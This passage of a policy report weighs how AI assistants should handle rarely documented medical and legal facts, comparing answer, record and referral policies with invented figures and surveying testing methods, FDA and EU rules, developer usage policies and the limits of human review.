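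A strict quotation rule would probably leave many questions unanswered. In their data, Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts and complete FDA labels together named only 26.7% of the contraindications in the database, although checking broader disease names would recover some of the rest. A matching name is also not enough to justify a quotation, because for about 9% of the contraindications that labels named, the matching sentences did not describe the danger.

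When the record doesn't cover a question, the assistant can refer the user to a professional. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction, which is a reason to word referrals carefully. But the study doesn't show what patients do when an assistant tells them to call a pharmacist. The value of this policy depends on how many of them call, which none of the medical or legal audits measured.

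The narrowest policy limits the service to topics that the operator has tested. For example, a tenancy assistant could cover only deposit rules, after staff had checked its answers for all fifty states. Conventional drug-interaction software similarly reports only the pairs in its database. None of the audits tested a language model restricted in this way. Such a model would also have to recognise questions outside its limits, which the search agent that described the wrong African companies often failed to do.

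### Three policies compared

An example with invented figures shows how to compare these policies. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them about rare facts. Answering from memory, the model is wrong on 2% of the common questions and 40% of the rare ones. An official record covers 600 of the rare questions, and the model gets 10% of those wrong when it uses the record.

With "record, then memory", the model uses the record where it can, answers 120 of the other 400 rare questions from memory, and refers the remaining 280 to a professional. With "record, then referral", it refers all 400.

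| Policy | Errors on common questions | Errors on rare questions | All errors | Referrals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 180 | 400 | 580 | 0 | 9,420 |
| Record, then memory | 180 | 108 | 288 | 280 | 9,432 |
| Record, then referral | 180 | 60 | 240 | 400 | 9,360 |

Referring the last 120 questions prevents 48 errors, which is worthwhile if an error does more than 120/48, or 2.5, times as much harm as a referral. The break-even point is 1 divided by the model's error rate on the questions being considered for referral, here 1/0.4. If the model answered only the questions it was surest of and got 20% of them wrong, the break-even point for referring them would rise to 5.

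The harm of a referral depends on whether the person can reach a professional. Suppose a quarter of the people referred never reach one, and going without an answer harms them half as much as a wrong answer would. On average, a referral then does one-eighth as much harm as a wrong answer, so referring all 400 is better. If nobody can reach a professional, a referral does half as much harm as a wrong answer, and it's better to let the model answer the 120 questions. The same assistant might therefore need different policies for a hospital ward and a remote village.

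The table's figures also hold only if the software recognises every rare question. Suppose that, under "record, then referral", it mistakes 200 of the 1,000 rare questions for common ones and answers them from memory, and that the record covers the same share of the remaining 800. The software would then make 308 errors and 320 referrals, more of both than under "record, then memory" with perfect recognition.

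### Why average accuracy misleads

The three policies answer 94.2%, 94.3% and 93.6% of all questions correctly. The policy with the fewest errors scores lowest because this measure gives a referral no more credit than a wrong answer.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A model that answers every question gets about 6% of all questions wrong, but 40% of the rare ones. If a referral and an error on a common question each do one unit of harm, and an error on a rare question does 20, the total harm is 8,180 units for answering everything, 2,620 for "record, then memory" and 1,780 for "record, then referral".

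An update can raise accuracy while making the system more dangerous. If a new model halved the error rate on common questions to 1% but raised it on rare ones to 45%, answering every question would produce 540 errors instead of 580. Accuracy would rise to 94.6%, but harm would rise from 8,180 to 9,090 units.

### Testing by rarity and severity

Before release, an operator can group test questions by how many documents state the fact and how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, four bands of document counts (none, 1–10, 11–100 and more than 100) and three levels of severity could give twelve groups. If the model's training text is secret, the counts have to come from a public collection, and someone should read a sample of the matches to check that they state the fact. A panel of professionals should rate severity before seeing any of the model's answers, since severity ratings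 differ even between commercial drug databases.

A random sample of users' questions would contain very few from the most dangerous groups. In the example, 1,000 random questions would include about 100 rare ones. If a tenth of those were life-threatening, the test would contain only ten such questions. A system with a 20% error rate on them would have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

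Testers should therefore draw enough questions from every group, report each group separately, and then weight the results by actual use:

expected harm per question = sum over groups of [share of questions × (error rate × harm per error + referral rate × harm per referral)].

The operator should set the highest acceptable error rate for each group before the test. If a group has too few separate facts to prove a low error rate, the operator can test every fact on a short list and refer everything else.

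Each group also needs questions that don't call for a warning, such as ones about two drugs that don't interact. Otherwise a system could pass by warning about everything. The test should cover the whole service, including its search system and its record. Some questions should include the important detail in the middle of a longer message, as patients often do.

### Monitoring and repairing the record

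User complaints are an unreliable way to detect failures after release. A patient who is wrongly told that two drugs are safe together has no reason to complain, and may never connect a later illness with the answer. Professionals should regularly check a sample of conversations that includes extra cases from the rare groups and from searches that found nothing.

When a pharmacist answers a referred question, staff can add the answer to the record with its source and date, and its jurisdiction if it concerns law. After a failure, staff should also look for related gaps. For instance, if the record lacks the myasthenia gravis warning for ciprofloxacin, they should check whether it has the warning for the other fluoroquinolones.

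Adding facts to the record doesn't necessarily reduce errors. If the record in the example grew to cover 100 more rare questions, "record, then referral" would make 300 referrals instead of 400, but its errors would rise from 240 to 250 because the model would still get 10% of the newly covered questions wrong. More people would get a right answer, but reducing errors would require better lookup and reading.

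Operators also need to review old entries. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, which found that more than a third of the drug articles it examined had not been updated a year after an FDA safety warning. Operators should also keep some test questions out of the repair process, because a system that now passes the questions used to repair it may not have improved on others.

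### What regulators and courts require

None of the main American or European rules explicitly requires tests on rarely attested facts.

Under American law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, interprets this exemption. Software that warns a doctor about drug interactions or contraindications can qualify if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The guidance also recommends that interaction alerts link to a trusted, current source, such as the government's online collection of drug labels. This recommendation is close to a policy of answering only with a quoted source.

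Software for emergencies doesn't qualify, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its advice. One of the FDA's examples is software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote. Software that makes recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products.

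The guidance comes closest to addressing rare cases when it recommends that developers describe their validation results so that professionals can see, for example, whether the software is untested or performs unevenly on some groups of patients. However, this recommendation does not extend to closing those gaps, and a rare group of patients is different from a fact that is rarely written down.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its risk-management rules, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, require developers to test these systems before release against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. If a developer listed missed contraindications as a separate hazard, a good average across hazards would not make up for a high risk of missing them. But the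 article doesn't specify how finely to divide hazards. The Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It also allowed the Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because patients ask it about drugs.

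Courts mostly regulate the person who signs a filing rather than the software. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind their arguments, whatever tools they use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person would check the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court for that region considered a similar rule but rejected it in 2024. Checks like these can catch an invented case, but they may not reveal a rarely cited decision that the model left out.

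### Developers' policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review individual medical or legal recommendations before someone receives them as advice. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation, and the recipient must know that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt, so explaining that ciprofloxacin is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis would need no review, but telling a particular patient whether to take it would. The rule is easiest to apply to a business that passes advice to its customers, and it is less clear how it applies to a patient who asks Claude directly.

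OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical or legal actions without human review. The previous version banned the "provision" of such advice more generally, but the law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the company's models for medical and legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms like these as a way for developers to shift liability to users.

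Both companies' policies rely heavily on a human reviewer, but neither requires an operator to measure how many errors that reviewer catches or to test its service on rare facts.

### What human review can catch

A licensed professional may not know an obscure fact. Suppose a model answers all 10,000 questions it is asked and makes 400 errors about rare facts. A reviewer who relies on memory and recognises a quarter of those errors would have to read all 10,000 answers to catch 100, and would miss the other 300. A reviewer who looked up every rare fact would catch many more, but most of the protection would then come from the record the reviewer consults.

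Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. The FDA distinguishes the error of following wrong advice from the error of failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A missing warning leads to the second. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA's concern rests on a single paper from 2004.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six invented cases. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all of them had been trained in using AI. The trial had no group working without advice, so it can't separate the harm of following bad advice from the loss of good advice. Its cases also didn't test rarely attested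 facts.

Results can be better when the software checks the professional. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model reviewed clinicians' decisions and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are averages over everyday primary care, so they don't show whether the tool caught rare dangers.

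Lawyers handled many of the invented citations in the court filings that Charlotin collects, which shows that human review often fails. We can't tell from these filings how often it succeeds, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers remove before filing.

Making a system more accurate could weaken review. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that people may stop questioning a system that is usually right. Their argument is conceptual, but it fits a service that is 98% accurate on the common questions its reviewers see most often. Article 14 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires developers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* whether awareness is enough, since the system's design and working conditions can also cause the bias.

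A better design would give the reviewer evidence to check. For a warning, the screen can show the exact sentence from the label. For a reassurance, it can list the sources searched and show whether they cover that kind of danger. An operator could measure the benefit by planting known errors about rare and common facts in simulated cases, then comparing reviewers who see only the answer with reviewers who also see the evidence. Adding a third group that works without the assistant would show whether its answers help or mislead reviewers.
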